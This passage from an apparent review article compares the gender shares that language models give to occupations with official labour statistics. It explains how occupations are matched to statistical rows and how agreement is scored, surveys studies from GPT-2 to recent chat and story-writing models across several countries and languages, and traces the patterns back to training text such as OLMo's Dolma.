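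Gadhia and colleagues matched "scientist" to the whole group of life, physical and social science occupations, in which 49.4% of workers are women. This group is broader than the usual meaning of "scientist" because it includes psychologists and a residual category of technicians. The technicians make up about a fifth of the group, and 59.7% of them are women. Women are 31.1% of chemists and materials scientists and 55.6% of medical scientists. If 40% of a model's scientists are women, that share is nine percentage points too low compared with the whole group, nine too high compared with chemists and materials scientists, and sixteen too low compared with medical scientists.

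Gadhia and colleagues also matched "teacher" and "engineer" to whole occupational groups. The education group is 74.4% female, but it includes preschool and kindergarten teachers (97.1%), secondary school teachers (56.5%), university teachers (52.3%) and librarians. The engineering group (19.3%) includes architects but excludes software developers, many of whom have "engineer" in their job title. "Entrepreneur" has no row, so they used the closest category, "Managers, all other" (37.7%).

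Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024) met the same difficulty in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, a study of how often writers mention a worker's gender. They used chief executives for "CEO" and police officers for "sheriff". For "attendant" they pooled the four rows with that word in their names: flight attendants; parking attendants; transportation service attendants; and dining room attendants together with bartenders' helpers. In the 2025 figures, women are 74.1% of flight attendants, 20.7% of parking attendants, and about 44% of the four rows combined. Of the large jobs in the pool, only the dining room workers are close to that average. A model that completes "the attendant" with "she" most of the time may be associating the word with flight attendants.

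Vague job titles tend to have official gender shares in the middle of the range, because they cover both mostly male and mostly female specialisms. A model's lean towards one gender is also most informative for these jobs, since a lean towards men is expected for a job like carpenter. A study should therefore publish which official row it matched to each title and recalculate its scores with any plausible alternative rows.

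### People the official share leaves out

The table counts people by the job they hold now. It doesn't show how many people applied, have the right training, or were hired this year. A qualified carpenter who drives a taxi for a living appears in it as a taxi driver.

Women are 45.6% of people in management, business and financial occupations, but their share varies with age. Combining the BLS figures for women and men in each age band gives about 49% among those aged 25 to 34 and 37% among those aged 65 and over. The official share averages people hired last spring with people who started decades ago under very different conditions. Age isn't a perfect guide to recent hiring, since women and men may also leave these jobs or win promotion at different rates, but one clearly can't infer the share among new entrants from the total.

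Ju and colleagues point out that the text models learn from and the labour figures may also come from different periods or cultures, and that some occupations, such as authors, are over-represented in sources like Wikipedia. They considered 2023 labour figures a reasonable match for Reddit comments written up to 2019, but that would be harder to defend for a training set that includes a century of novels. A model that understates the 2025 share of women among lawyers could be reproducing the 1985 share quite accurately.

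The survey also records only two genders, although Ju and colleagues cite estimates that between 0.68% and 1% of people in the United States are non-binary. So when a model writes "they", there is no official percentage to compare it with.

Other countries have their own figures, which can differ a good deal. For *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) collected occupational data for four countries in October 2022. Their American data came from an earlier edition of the BLS table and their British data from the Annual Population Survey, also a household survey. The French figures came from the labour ministry's statistics department and the Norwegian ones from a public website about education and careers. These sources divide work into 314 occupations for the United States, 325 for the United Kingdom, 415 for Norway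 and 235 for France.

Touileb and colleagues call an occupation balanced if women make up 45% to 55% of it. Architects and lawyers are balanced in the Norwegian data, and paramedics are balanced in the British data. In the 2025 American table, women are 29.8% of architects, 42.9% of lawyers and 28.5% of paramedics. The three years between the two sets of figures can hardly explain gaps of fifteen points or more for architects and paramedics. English is the main language of several countries, so an English prompt about a paramedic doesn't determine which country's figure the answer should resemble.

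### Five ways to score agreement

Once every occupation has a model female share $m_i$ and an official female share $o_i$, there are several ways to summarise how well the two agree across $n$ occupations. The *correlation* measures how closely the points follow a rising straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (o_i-\bar o)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (o_i-\bar o)^2\;\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

A bar over a letter means the average over all occupations. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, whichever line that is. The *slope* $b$ and *intercept* $a$ describe the line itself:

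$$m_i\approx a+b\,o_i,\qquad b=\frac{\sum_i (o_i-\bar o)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sum_i (o_i-\bar o)^2},\qquad a=\bar m-b\,\bar o$$

The slope is the number of points by which the model's share rises when the official share rises by one point. The intercept is the line's prediction for a job with no women in it. The last two scores work directly with the gaps:

$$\text{mean signed error}=\frac1n\sum_i (m_i-o_i),\qquad \text{mean absolute error}=\frac1n\sum_i |m_i-o_i|$$

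The *mean signed error* is positive when the model produces too many women on average and negative when it produces too few. The *mean absolute error* ignores direction and gives the average size of the gaps.

The table below shows how these scores differ, using two invented models and the official share of women in four jobs from the 2025 figures. "Lift" raises the share of women in every job. "Stretch" pushes every share towards 0 or 100%, whichever is nearer.

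| Occupation | Official female share | Lift | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenters | 3.1% | 20% | 1% |
| Software developers | 20.3% | 42% | 10% |
| Lawyers | 42.9% | 65% | 36% |
| Registered nurses | 87.3% | 97% | 99% |

Lift would lead readers to think that most lawyers and a fifth of carpenters are women, while Stretch makes occupational segregation look even more extreme than it is. Their scores are as follows.

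| Score | Exact match with the workforce | Lift | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Slope | 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Intercept (points) | 0 | 21.6 | −9.6 |
| Mean signed error (points) | 0 | +17.6 | −1.9 |
| Mean absolute error (points) | 0 | 17.6 | 7.8 |
| Average distance from 50% (points) | 30.3 | 25.0 | 38.0 |

The correlation is 0.99 for both Lift and Stretch, so a paper that reported only that figure would make them look equally faithful to the workforce. Adding the same number of points to every share, or multiplying every share by the same positive number, leaves a correlation unchanged, and the two models do something close to that. Correlation measures whether a model puts jobs in roughly the right order with roughly the right relative spacing. That was enough for word vectors, but for percentages it leaves out most of what one wants to know.

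The correlation also depends heavily on which jobs are in the sample. OccuGender, for example, uses only very male and very female occupations. On a list like that, a model could rate every job in the male half as 20% female and every job in the female half as 80% female, and its ratings would still correlate very strongly with the official figures, even though they would miss all the differences within each half.

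The slope and intercept do separate the two models. Lift's intercept is more than 20 points too high, and its slope is a little too low because nurses are already so close to 100% women that there is little room to raise their share. Stretch has a slope of 1.20, so two jobs whose shares of women differ by ten points in the workforce differ by about twelve in its answers, which indicates an exaggerated stereotype. Its negative intercept, like the ones Döll and colleagues found with masked pronouns, can be read as no women.

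Mean signed error makes Stretch look more accurate than the other scores do. Stretch's answers are wrong for all four jobs, but they put too few women in three and too many in the fourth, so the errors nearly cancel. Weighting each job by the number of people in it moves the error from −1.9 to +0.9, because the 3.5 million nurses outweigh the rest. The same answers could therefore support a claim that the model underrepresents women or that it overrepresents them, depending on the weighting.

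The mean absolute error avoids the cancellation, but it gives a one-point error the same weight whatever the occupation's share of women. Stretch is off by 2.1 points for carpenters and 6.9 points for lawyers, yet the smaller error removes two out of every three women carpenters from its answers, while the larger one removes about one woman lawyer in six. Ratios are also useful for jobs where the share of women is close to 0 or 100%.

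The final row of the table gives the average distance from an equal split, a simple parity benchmark. Lift is closer to an equal split than Stretch (25 points against 38), although Stretch is closer to the official figures (7.8 points against 17.6). Lift is also closer to an equal split than the American workforce is. Which model is better depends on what one wants a model to do.

### Ten older models scored on both benchmarks

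Touileb and colleagues made this choice explicit by scoring every model twice, once against equality and once against the real distribution. Most earlier work had used equality alone, and they argued that the second comparison was also worth making. They tested four Norwegian, four English and two French models. All ten predate today's assistants, and the English ones were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by predicting masked words in a sentence.

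For each occupation, the study built sentences from 28 gendered words or phrases, such as "she", "the uncle" and "the sisters", and six phrases for having a job, in the past, present and future tense. This produced 48,984 sentences for the American occupations alone. The study then masked the gendered word, recorded the probability the model gave it, and averaged the probabilities into a female and a male score for each occupation.

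They then sorted the occupations into three categories: female-dominated (more than 55% women), male-dominated (more than 55% men) and balanced (anything between). The *descriptive score* is the percentage of a model's results that fall in the same category as in the official data. The *normative score*, a parity benchmark, is the percentage that fall in the balanced category, regardless of the official data.

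Every model scored poorly on parity. The highest normative score was 18.55%, for a Norwegian model, and RoBERTa's were between 0 and 0.31%. Descriptive scores were higher, ranging from 34% to 49%. The larger BERT model scored highest, with 48.88% on the American data. Both sizes of RoBERTa scored 42.81%, behind the two BERT models.

RoBERTa's score of 42.81% came entirely from female-dominated occupations. It scored zero on male-dominated occupations, so it never linked a job done mostly by men with men. Its normative score was almost zero too, which means that it hardly ever put those jobs in the balanced band either. RoBERTa must have assigned practically every occupation, including carpenter, to women, and it was right whenever the occupation happened to be female-dominated. The score is therefore not evidence that the model had learned who does which job. Two models of different sizes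 got the same score to two decimal places because both gave the same answer for practically every occupation.

The British results support this reading. On the British list, both RoBERTa models had a descriptive score of 34.56%, again entirely from female-dominated jobs. This was lower than their American score because the British list had a smaller proportion of female-dominated occupations, and a model that always answers "women" gets a score equal to that proportion. RoBERTa was therefore no worse at representing British workers than American ones.

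Any score that counts correct categories needs to be compared with the score for such a constant answer. The best BERT result, 49%, is only six points above RoBERTa's 42.81%. Similar totals can also hide differences in which jobs the models classify correctly. Among the Norwegian models, NB-BERT Large scored slightly higher than NorBERT (40.90% against 39.31%), but 33.82 of its points came from female-dominated jobs and only 6.95 from male-dominated ones. NorBERT's points were more evenly divided, with 22.34 from female-dominated jobs and 15.50 from male-dominated ones, so it arguably distinguished women's work from men's better despite its lower total. The two French models earned all their points from male-dominated occupations, the reverse of RoBERTa's pattern.

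Sorting jobs into categories also hides the size of a model's errors, as Lift and Stretch show. Under the 55% rule, the official figures make carpenters, developers and lawyers male-dominated and nurses female-dominated. Stretch puts all four in the right category, so it would have a descriptive score of 100% even though it exaggerates every imbalance. Lift wrongly makes lawyers female-dominated and gets the other three right. Both would have a normative score of zero, because neither puts any job between 45% and 55% women. The categories also ignore the order of jobs within them. A model that gave carpenters 60% women and nurses 95% would get the same result as RoBERTa, even though it correctly ranked nursing as the more female job.

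Touileb and colleagues advise against ranking models across languages, because each country's list contains different occupations. Models tested on the same list can still be compared, but those comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. The lesson about constant answers applies to any newer model that strongly favours one gender overall.

### What each benchmark takes for granted

A descriptive benchmark treats a prompt with no stated gender as a request for a random draw from the workforce. In a hundred stories about a carpenter, the carpenter should then be a woman in roughly three, and in a hundred stories about a nurse, the nurse should be a man in roughly thirteen. This makes sense for some uses, such as generating an artificial population to test a survey of American workers, or answering a question about the share of women among carpenters, which has a correct answer.

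For other uses the assumption is harder to accept. It makes the current workforce of one country in one year the standard for users everywhere, including whatever part of that workforce's makeup comes from past exclusion. It also applies only to large numbers of answers. If 3.1% of a model's carpenters are women, nearly every reader who asks for a single story about a carpenter will get one about a man.

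A parity benchmark is based on the idea that a job title should carry no information about gender, so that without other clues women and men are equally likely. In nursing, parity means fewer women, although people often take it to mean more. An evenly split set of nurses would have almost four times the real proportion of men. The 50% figure is also arbitrary, because if the aim is for gender to be independent of occupation, one could equally well use 47.1%, women's share of all employed people. The 45% to 55% band in the scheme of Touileb and colleagues includes both figures.

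The weakness of a parity score is that it penalises accuracy. If a writer asks for a realistic account of an American building site and the model describes a crew that is half women, the model gets a perfect score but has not done what the writer asked. This objection is weaker when the text is meant to show what is possible rather than what is typical, as in a careers leaflet for schoolchildren.

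One could ask for different behaviour in each of these situations, so no single score would describe how good a model is. Touileb and colleagues recommend reporting scores on both benchmarks, which at least keeps readers from mistaking agreement with the workforce for fairness, or an even split for knowledge of the world. Neither benchmark provides a rule for choosing between actual applicants.

Descriptive and parity scores also both assume that the model should pick a gender. A model that writes about "the carpenter" for three paragraphs without a pronoun, or uses "they" throughout, has still followed the prompt, which didn't specify a gender. Reports should therefore give the percentage of answers that leave gender open alongside either score.

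## What the comparisons have found

Researchers comparing language models with labour statistics have reached different conclusions about whether the models exaggerate or understate occupational segregation. In 2021, researchers found that GPT-2 slightly understated it. Two years later, others found that chat models exaggerated it. In stories written by models released since then, women outnumber men even in some jobs held mostly by men. The models changed over those years, but a good part of the disagreement comes from researchers setting different tasks and using different scores.

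### GPT-2 and the workforce of 2019

Kirk and colleagues tested the small version of GPT-2, a base model that was the most downloaded text generator on the Hugging Face website in May 2021. They kept the default settings to see what a non-expert user would get. Their basic template was "The man works as a" or "The woman works as a", and GPT-2 completed each version 7,000 times. Other prompts added an ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political affiliation, or began with one of 200 popular first names from around the world. GPT-2 produced 396,000 completions in total, 14,000 of them from the basic template.

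GPT-2 gave women a narrower range of jobs than men. Eight jobs made up half of the outputs for women, while 16 made up half of those for men. In the basic template, GPT-2 made 14% of the women waitresses and 11% nurses, although only about 4% of employed American women were nurses. The five most frequent jobs accounted for 41% of GPT-2's outputs for women, whereas the five most common jobs among American women accounted for 17%. For men, the figures were 24% and 14%.

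All these percentages run from gender to job, so Kirk and colleagues had to turn them around before they could use official female shares. They took the 50 jobs that GPT-2 mentioned most and found a matching category for 44 of them in the Bureau of Labor Statistics data for 2019. They then calculated how GPT-2 had divided each job among eight combinations of gender and ethnicity. Each combination had received the same number of prompts, so it made up 12.5% of the model's artificial population, whatever its size in the United States. They corrected for this by rescaling:

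$$\text{adjusted share}_{i,c}=\frac{G_c\,E_c}{0.125}\times\text{share}_{i,c}$$

Here $\text{share}_{i,c}$ is the share of job $i$ that GPT-2 gave to group $c$, and $G_c$ and $E_c$ are the shares of American workers with that group's gender and ethnicity, respectively. If a group makes up 5% of workers, the formula multiplies its share of every job by 0.4. The correction for women as a whole is small, a factor of 0.94, because they were about 47% of workers and half of the prompts.

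After rescaling, GPT-2 put the jobs in much the same order as the official figures. Kirk and colleagues measured this with *Kendall's tau*, which compares two rankings one pair of jobs at a time:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders, and the denominator is the total number of pairs among $n$ jobs. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated ones have a tau near 0. For women, tau was 0.628. If there are no ties, GPT-2 and the official figures matched on which job had more women in 81% of pairs.

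The mean squared error was 0.0238, the square root of which is 0.154, so a typical error was about 15 percentage points. Kirk and colleagues call this a high accuracy, which seems fair for distinguishing male-dominated jobs such as plumbing from female-dominated ones such as nursing, but generous for jobs with a more even split. GPT-2 overestimated women's share by an average of 8.7 points in jobs where they were less than 25% of workers, and underestimated it by an average of 6.5 points where they were more than 75%. Exceptions included bus drivers, where GPT-2 gave too few women, and social workers, where it gave too many. Kirk and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 mostly reflected the workforce and that its deviations tended to be towards parity. They suggest that people may write more about exceptional cases, such as men who work as nurses.

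The lean towards parity is weaker evidence of a softened stereotype than it sounds. If 3% of the workers in a job are women, a model's figure can be at most three points too low but up to 97 points too high, so even random errors will tend to push it up. In jobs done almost entirely by women, they will tend to push it down. The rescaling may add to this effect, because the formula as printed has no step that makes a job's shares add up to 100% again. If Kirk and colleagues calculated their results exactly this way, a job that GPT-2 gave only to women would get an adjusted female share of 94%, and much of the 6.5-point shortfall could come from the rescaling.

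The narrow range of jobs given to women is a separate result, and it doesn't hold for every later model. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave engineering jobs to 95.2% of the men, while the women were mainly teachers (24.4%), engineers (22.2%) and executives (21.4%). If there were equal numbers of men and women, women would make up 19% of this model's engineers, almost exactly their official share of architecture and engineering occupations. A model can therefore match the official gender split for a job and still badly misrepresent what men do for a living.

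### Ambiguous sentences

In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four chat models sentences like "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. They wrote 15 such sentences, each with one job that people see as male and one they see as female. Swapping the pronoun and the order of the jobs produced 60 versions, and each model answered each version three times.

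The grammar allows either reading, so a careful answer would point out the ambiguity, but the models did so only 5% of the time. Otherwise they were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male job when it was "he". If these figures are odds, they correspond to about 87% and 77% of the choices. When the sentence named the doctor as Mary and the nurse as John, the models matched the pronoun to the right person at least 97% of the time. They could therefore follow a sentence that contradicted the stereotype, but relied on the stereotype when the grammar left the answer open.

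Kotek and colleagues then plotted how often the models chose each job against its official share of women or men. With "she", the models chose stereotypically female jobs more often than the official figures would predict, and stereotypically male jobs less often. The researchers saw no similar effect for "he", and concluded that the models amplified the imbalance of the workforce, at least for women.

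This appears to contradict the GPT-2 result, but a single model with a single set of associations could produce both. Suppose a model has learned that 87% of nurses and 45% of doctors are women (the figure for doctors is invented). If either person is equally likely to have been late, the probability that "she" is the nurse is

$$\frac{0.87}{0.87+0.45}=66\%$$

A model that drew its answers in proportion to these probabilities would choose the nurse two times out of three, but one that always gave its most probable answer would choose the nurse every time. The models in this experiment gave the same answer on all three attempts 90% of the time, so they seem to have mostly given their most probable answer, whereas GPT-2 drew each job at random.

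The calculation also shows that the official share isn't quite the right yardstick for this task, because the chance that "she" refers to the nurse depends on the share of women among doctors as well as among nurses. A model that knew the workforce perfectly and answered in proportion to those chances would choose the nurse 66% of the time, rather than the official 87%. Gaps between the choices and the official figures therefore come partly from how the jobs are paired.

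The exaggeration still affects people who use such a model. Someone who asks about the sentence sees "the nurse", with no sign that the doctor was nearly as plausible. But the experiment can't show that the model's underlying associations were stronger than the workforce figures. Post-training could also explain part of the difference, because Kirk and colleagues tested a base model, Kotek and colleagues tested chat assistants, and neither team ran the other's task.

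### More women in a familiar order

A different pattern appears when newer assistants write stories. For *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, Spillner asked ChatGPT for short stories about people in various occupations. Almost all the characters in typically female professions were women. Blue-collar workers were often men, as expected, but the doctors were women too.

*LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024) found much the same in four other models. The contrast was sharpest in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Men made up 1% of its software engineers, 1% of its lawyers and 6% of its chief executives, compared with official figures of 80%, 61% and 69%. But they made up 95% to 100% of its butchers, farmers, firefighters and construction workers.

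Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) studied this pattern across ten models and 106 occupations in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*. (They are not the team behind the OccuGender benchmark.) Without mentioning gender, they asked each model for the opening and setting of a story, including the full name of a main character with a given job. Each model wrote 75 stories per occupation in separate sessions, or 7,950 stories per model. A program then inferred gender from the characters' names, and its results matched human labels in 98.77% of the 3,000 stories checked.

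Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of a model's characters. They were at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, while men reached that share in only five. Jobs that are fairly mixed or have slightly more men in reality, such as lawyer, were often female-dominated in the models' output.

The team then asked whether the models' rankings of the occupations were closer to the workforce or to people's beliefs about it. The beliefs came from a 2003 study in which participants rated how male or female each occupation seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. This table shows six of the ten models. The last column shows by how many percentage points, on average, a model's female share exceeded the official one.

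| Model | Kendall's tau with official figures | Kendall's tau with human ratings | Excess of women over official figures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.74 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.46 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.57 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.64 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.56 | 0.64 | 29.2 |

All ten models agreed more closely with the human ratings than with the labour data. The proportion of women they wrote about differed greatly from that in the workforce, but the order of the jobs still followed the stereotype. Garg and colleagues had also found that word vectors matched people's beliefs more closely than the facts, and Kotek and colleagues found the same in the chat models they tested. With "he", those models' choices had a tau of 0.67 with human ratings and 0.50 with official figures. With "she",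 the gap was much smaller (0.49 against 0.46).

The preference is consistent, but its size is harder to judge. For GPT-4o the gap is only 0.03, and Chen, Zhan and colleagues tested whether each tau differed from zero, not whether the two differed from each other. The ten models also answered about the same occupations, so their results aren't independent. The official figures may be at a disadvantage because they are coarser. "Writer" and "author", for example, have separate human ratings but share one row in the official table. Kotek and colleagues had chosen their occupations from human ratings, which could also favour the ratings.

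### Closer to beliefs or to the official figures?

*Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Bas, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Bas compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, with ratings from the same 2003 study and official figures for 2023. All five were closer to the official figures than to the ratings.

Her prompts described a worker in a short sentence, such as one about an accountant who keeps financial records, and told the model to answer only "male" or "female". She read the probabilities of the two answers and compared them with each benchmark using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For two genders it is

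$$D=m\ln\frac{m}{q}+(1-m)\ln\frac{1-m}{1-q}$$

where $m$ is the model female share and $q$ is the benchmark's female share. The divergence is zero if the two are equal and grows as they move apart. It therefore depends on the percentages themselves, whereas Kendall's tau depends only on their order.

This difference could explain the disagreement. Suppose that 3% of plumbers are women, and that people give plumbers an average rating of 6.1 out of 7. Chen, Zhan and colleagues convert ratings to percentages by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6, which makes plumbers 85% male. If a model makes 1% of plumbers women, its divergence is about 0.009 from the official figure and about 0.124 from the rating, so it looks far closer to the labour data. But people who chose 6 on that scale were not estimating that about 15% of plumbers are women. A seven-point scale tends to produce moderate percentages,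 so a model that gives extreme answers will look closer to the official figures for heavily segregated jobs, even if it learned everything from stereotypes.

In the stories, too, the models' percentages of women were closer to the official figures than to the human ratings, though the models ranked the jobs more like the raters did. For all ten models, the average excess of women was about five percentage points smaller against the official figures than against the ratings.

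Bas also compared the models with an equal split, and all five were further from it than from the official figures. Her two benchmarks covered different occupations, 404 with human ratings and 316 with labour data, which may explain some of the gap between them. The forced choice also matters, since Döll and colleagues had found that how the question is asked can change GPT-4o's female share by tens of percentage points.

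### Other countries, other languages and newer models

Nearly all these results compare models with the American workforce. In a master's thesis at ETH Zurich, *A Tale as Old as Time* (2025), Konstantina Timoleon compared commercial and open models with Swiss labour statistics. According to Gadhia and colleagues, who used a similar set-up, she found a skew towards women when the model had to supply the gender itself. The surplus of women is therefore probably not due only to the American figures. Gadhia and colleagues found it again in 2026 with OLMo 3 and the 2025 American data, in all but the most male-dominated occupations.

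Newer models aren't necessarily less biased. In *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), 12 models each invented 10,000 people with occupations. The comparison adds up the gaps between the percentage of men and the percentage of women who hold each occupation. The total was 54 for both GPT-4 and the much newer GPT-5 nano, and 90 for Mistral-medium. Half the total is the share of women who would have to change occupation to match the men, so 27% for the first two models and 45% for Mistral-medium. GPT-5 mini did considerably worse than GPT-5 nano. GPT-4 made 97% of its nurses women, about ten points more than the American share.

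*AI, Bias, and Inclusion* appeared in November 2026 but analyses 360 stories by GPT-3.5, a model several generations old. The stories covered nine professions in Canada, Germany, India and Bangladesh. Overall, 52.2% of the characters were men, but in every country at least 90% of the construction workers were men.

The surplus of women may also depend on the language and the kind of text. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Few countries outside the West have detailed statistics on who does which work, so the researchers built a benchmark by asking 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who usually performs each of 12 occupations and ten household tasks. For the occupations, the American answers correlated with official figures at 0.95, even though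 the sample was only 30 people. The correlation in India was 0.42 overall and 0.89 for five formal-sector jobs. Official surveys tend to undercount women in informal work, so the weaker overall match doesn't necessarily mean that the respondents were wrong.

Kazemi and colleagues first asked the models directly who performs each role, and then asked them to write material for films, podcasts and other media featuring a person in that role. The direct answers followed the survey closely, with an average correlation of 0.81 across the five general-purpose models. For the same five models, the average share of men across the 22 roles rose from 44% in the direct answers to 66% in the media texts, and the share for cooks rose from 16% to 79%.

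The shift was large in Hindi and Yoruba, smaller in Swahili, and absent in Hausa. When the prompt was in English, the shift for Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian characters was small and not statistically significant. An evaluation only in English would have missed most of the shift.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the surplus of women in stories. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the difference to their prompts, which specified a role, a nationality and a language, and to the earlier work's use of names rather than pronouns to identify gender. The format probably matters too, since a request for a film script may lead a model to follow the conventions of film, where content analyses find about three men for every woman. Nearly half of the roles were household tasks, so the averages can't be compared directly with workforce shares.

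Studies in other languages also tend to find more men in model output. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, the contrast between male and female professions was sharper in Persian than in English. *Cross-Lingual Gender Bias in LLMs through Workplace Scenario Simulations* (2025) covers 4,050 workplace dialogues in French, German and Russian, in which about 60% of the gendered forms were masculine. That figure is difficult to interpret because speakers of these languages often use the masculine form for a person whose gender they don't know. In *Job Unfair* (2025), models also struggled to produce gender-neutral wording, more so in Italian than in English. Image generators draw too many men even when the job titles are in English. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), women made up between 1% and 18% of the scientists they drew, compared with 48% in the American figures.

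### Level and ordering

Many of the apparent contradictions disappear if one separates the *level* of a model's female shares from their *ordering*. The level is the average female share across occupations, and the ordering is how occupations rank by that share. Claims that a model is "biased towards women" are usually about the level and claims that it is "stereotyped" are usually about the ordering, so both can be true of the same model.

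A calculation shows how the two are compatible. The odds of a woman are the number of women per man, so a job with 20% women has odds of 0.25. Suppose a model starts from the official share of women in each job and multiplies the odds by five.

| Occupation | Official female share, 2025 | Share after multiplying the odds by five |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenters | 3.1% | 13.8% |
| Software developers | 20.3% | 56.0% |
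| Lawyers | 42.9% | 79.0% |
| Registered nurses | 87.3% | 97.2% |
| Average | 38.4% | 61.5% |

The overall female share rises by 23 points, but the occupations stay in the same order, so Kendall's tau with the official figures is still 1. Developers and lawyers become mostly female, while carpenters remain overwhelmingly male. This is roughly the pattern that Chen, Zhan and colleagues found, and it can arise without any change in how the model's associations differ between jobs.

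Some methods can measure only the level or only the ordering. Kirk and colleagues decided how many prompts would be about women, so their study measures GPT-2's ordering but not its level. When Chen, Zhan and colleagues left the main characters of stories up to GPT-2 XL, a larger version, 82% were men. GPT-2 may therefore have a strong general tendency to write about men, even though it broadly matched the workforce job by job. Bas's divergence combines level and ordering in one number, so it can't show which of them is off.

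The overall share of women and the ordering of occupations can also change together. Gemini 1.5 Pro made almost all its software engineers women. A uniform shift across occupations would have to raise the odds of a character being a woman about 400-fold to produce this, which would also make a trade with as few women as carpentry about 93% female. Yet this model's construction workers were nearly all men. The model raised the share of women in office jobs but left it unchanged in manual ones, which changes the ordering. It also had the lowest tau of the ten models in the story study. Education may be one influence, because Gadhia and colleagues found that, with occupation held constant, giving a character a university degree doubled the odds that OLMo 3 would make that character a woman.

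Kazemi and colleagues tried to correct the male skew in media texts by adding a request for "diverse and balanced representation across genders" to the prompt. GPT-5.1 then wrote about more women than men, but the ordering also slightly reversed. The correlation between its characters' gender and the local survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22, meaning that women now tended to appear in the roles that people associate with men.

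## Where the associations come from in training

In the few models whose training researchers can trace from start to finish, the ranking of occupations from most male to most female comes mostly from the base model's training text. Post-training mainly raises the overall share of women among the workers in the model's answers, and nobody has yet explained why. The best evidence comes from two generations of OLMo, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data along with the models.

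### Text is not a census

A base model could learn something close to the official share of women in each occupation if people wrote about workers in proportion to their numbers. But Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, questioned the assumption that things appear in text as often as they happen in the world. The mismatch between the two is called *reporting bias*. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, give the example that "people murder" is a more likely phrase than "people breathe", because breathing is too obvious to mention.

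Ju and colleagues counted how often adjectives such as "male" or "female" came with 37 job titles in 3 billion words of Wikipedia and 119 billion words of Reddit comments. Reddit users mentioned gender more often in jobs with more women, whether the adjective was "female" or "male" (correlations of about 0.5). On Wikipedia this effect was weak. How often gender was mentioned was only weakly related to whether one gender dominated the job (the correlation was 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia), though one might expect writers to mention a worker's gender when it is unusual, as in "female carpenter". Many of the Reddit comments were not really about work, and the vast majority of those the researchers read about "female nurses", "male nurses" and similar jobs contained derogatory or sexually explicit content.

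This test could easily miss a habit of mentioning workers' gender when it is unusual for their job, because such workers are rare. If writers mentioned the gender of half of all women carpenters and of no men, fewer than 2% of carpenters would be described with a gendered adjective. An evenly mixed job in which writers mentioned everyone's gender 5% of the time would score higher. A better test would compare how often writers mention the gender of women and of men in the same job, but researchers can't tell a worker's gender from text that doesn't mention it.

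Photo captions solve this problem, since the picture usually shows the worker. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined the captioned pictures used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. If writers treated carpenters the same way, the female share among carpenters whose gender they stated would be

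$$\frac{0.031\times0.68}{0.031\times0.68+0.969\times0.30}=6.8\%$$

instead of the official 3.1%. This kind of reporting bias therefore moves male-dominated jobs towards parity, as Kirk and colleagues suspected, but not very far.

The choice of whom to write about has the opposite effect, and probably a larger one. Women were the subjects of 20.38% of biographies on the English Wikipedia in June 2026, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a volunteer group that writes more biographies of women. UN Women's *Half the world only a quarter of the news* (2025) puts women at 26% of the people seen, heard or quoted in the news, up only nine points in 30 years. By comparison, women are 47.1% of employed Americans.

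Some of the gap on Wikipedia reflects old workforces, since an encyclopedia covers people who worked when women could not enter many professions. Selecting for fame adds to the gap, because people who entered a profession recently have had less time to become well known. But Bayer and Czarking0 (2026), in *Women in blue?*, review research in which female biology professors have become more likely than their male colleagues to have a Wikipedia biography.

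Larger models can overcome some reporting bias. "Green banana" is more common in books than "yellow banana", and the older model RoBERTa gave green as the usual colour of bananas. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found that Google's much larger PaLM, after being shown five examples, named the right colour for 81% of objects that have one typical colour. Choosing the colour that books mention most often with each object gave the right answer for only 44%. But Kamath and colleagues found that larger models that process both images and text were no better at counting objects or describing where they are, because captions rarely contain that information.

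News reports and government publications give official figures for the share of women in each occupation, so a large model can learn them. It may still not use them when it writes a story. The models that Kazemi and colleagues tested gave fairly accurate answers about who does which job, but the people in the media texts they wrote were mostly men.

### The first OLMo and its training text

Thaler and colleagues compared the first OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, with Dolma, the text it was trained on. For each of 220 occupations, they took 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Homemaker had the highest share of female words, at 84.8%. For most occupations, the share of female words was lower than women's share of American workers in that occupation.

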